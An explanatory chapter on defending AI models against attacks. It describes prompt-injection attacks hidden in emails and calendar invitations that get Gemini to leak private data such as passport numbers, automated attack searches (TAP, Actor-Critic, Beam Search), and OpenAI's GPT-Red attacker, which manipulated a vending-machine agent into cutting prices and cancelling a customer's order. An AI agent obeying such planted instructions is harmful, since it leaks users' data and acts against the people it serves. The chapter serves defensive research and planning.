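Shi and colleagues consider an attacker who sends the user an email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. The attacker may know roughly what the user will ask, such as "summarise my last email", but doesn't know the private data in the conversation. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the attacker that data, such as a passport number. Each injection has to work across many conversations, so the team tested it on 500 conversations they hadn't used to build it.

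Their version of TAP, the tree search from the previous section, needed a new objective because a function call either leaks the data or doesn't, so that result alone can't show whether the search is getting closer. They scored each reply by how many edits would turn it into the desired function call. Two other attacks used the model's output probabilities. In Actor-Critic, one model rewrites the injection using another's criticism. Beam Search adds random tokens to the injection and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.

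To train Gemini 2.5, the team used the attacks in three steps:

1. Write varied conversations with different tools and invented private data.
2. Generate injections that succeed, and insert them into the conversations.
3. Produce a good reply to each attacked conversation by adding a warning to the prompt, and keep only replies that carry out the user's request and ignore the injection.

The team fine-tuned the model on the resulting pairs. They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the replies from the third step because it strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows attack success rates from new searches the team ran against each model.

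| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, which Shi and colleagues report as a reduction of about 47% (in percentage points). The improvement carried over to the calendar tool for two of the attacks, but TAP still succeeded almost every time. TAP's best email injection also took fewer queries against Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than against Gemini 2.0 (2,700). The two models also differ in other ways, so adversarial training may not account for the whole change.

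Replaying old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Developers therefore have to search for new attacks before deciding that a retrained model is safer.

In the hardest case, a simple safeguard outside the model helped more than retraining. Following the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. But the warning can also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works less well against more complex attacks.

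Google DeepMind says that adversarial training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities, and offers this as a counterexample to the view that such training always harms them. The public evidence is that Gemini 2.5 scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard for chat models, matching other top models at the time. A comparison with Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data would be stronger evidence.

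Shi and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unsolved. They used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, and they can't quantify the protection against others. Their tests covered only text-based attacks that needed a single extra function call. More capable models weren't always more robust, and some that followed instructions better were easier to attack. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards at every level, including designs such as CaMeL that treat the model as an untrusted component.

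### OpenAI's programmes for Atlas and GPT-5.6

For Atlas, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. The model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model revises the draft and tries again several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its model has an advantage over outside attackers.

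OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the results to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and it imitates techniques it sees real attackers use. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks lasting dozens or hundreds of steps.

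In December 2025 OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent in response to one class of prompt injection attacks. It published no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much the update helped. It says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its requests for confirmation and give it narrow instructions.

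#### GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a later OpenAI programme of the same kind and give detailed results. GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. It learned by self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other:

1. The training system picks a task and one place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result.
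2. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tests it on a defender and revises it.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final injection succeeds within the rules. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
4. Both models update their parameters.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from refusing everything. Early attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when they faced only one defender, so GPT-Red trained against many defenders.

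In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and one that kept training alongside the defender. The third produced the most robust defenders on held-out direct injections. This supports improving the attacker during training, although a fixed attacker can still write new attacks, unlike a fixed collection of prompts.

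OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The first figure below comes from OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), and the rest come from Wallace and colleagues.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 attack competition | Below 4% |
| Human-written injections from that competition | 0%, after a manual check |
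| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks held out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

The last row shows the hardest test, because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back whole datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. Some failures in these tests reflect ambiguous tasks or grading errors.

These are OpenAI's own figures. GPT-Red had trained on defenders up to GPT-5.5, so the figures don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker trained further on GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is still far from solved and GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

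OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to test finished systems. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested. It doesn't release GPT-Red because that would give real attackers the same skills.

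### A worked choice for a small team

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 photographs of damaged goods a month and uses an image classifier to approve refunds. A mistake on an honest photograph costs $2 in staff time, and a fraudulent refund costs $100. The team can leave the model unchanged and keep testing it with attacks, retrain it adversarially, or restrict what the system does with the model's outputs.

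The team should start by attacking the current model, because this takes far less compute than retraining and the result affects every option. If the shop's results matched those of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network would have 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under attack, while the PGD-trained one would have 87.3% and 45.8%.

Retraining would add mistakes on 7.9% of honest photographs, at an average cost of $0.158 each. It would stop another 42.3% of attacks, saving $42.30 per attempted fraud. If $n$ of the photographs each month are attacks, retraining pays for itself when

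$$42.3\,n > 0.158\,(10{,}000 - n),$$

which means more than about 37 attacks a month, ignoring the cost of the training itself.

The shop could restrict automatic payment to $20 and have a person approve the rest. Suppose the extra checks cost $600 a month and catch every fraud they cover. The attack still fools the classifier 96.5% of the time, but each success costs the shop $80 less, an average saving of $77.20 per attempt. The restriction therefore pays for itself from eight attempts a month. Once it is in place, retraining saves only $8.46 per attempt and is worthwhile only above 180 attempts a month.

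On these numbers, the team should only test while it sees fewer than eight attempts a month, add the restriction above that, and retrain as well if attempts pass 180. Several results could change this plan:

- **Retraining costs less accuracy than expected.** If the shop's own model loses only 2 points, retraining without the restriction pays from ten attacks a month. Bunzel similarly suggests that a company might accept a 2-point loss as insurance but find a 10-point loss unusable.
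- **Realistic attackers rarely succeed.** If the shop blocks accounts after a few rejected photographs and attacks within that limit work only 5% of the time, the restriction saves $4 per attempt. It then needs 150 attempts a month to pay for itself, so testing alone may be enough.
- **Fraudsters use other changes.** If they crop photographs or submit pictures of someone else's broken goods, training against small pixel changes won't help. The shop needs other checks, such as asking for the item back.
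- **Staff can't provide a useful check.** A person can see that an item is undamaged despite small pixel changes. If the decision has to be immediate, or people can't judge the input either, retraining becomes more attractive.
- **A new attack defeats the retrained model.** If an attack designed for the new version succeeds about as often as before, the team should keep the old model and its higher clean accuracy.
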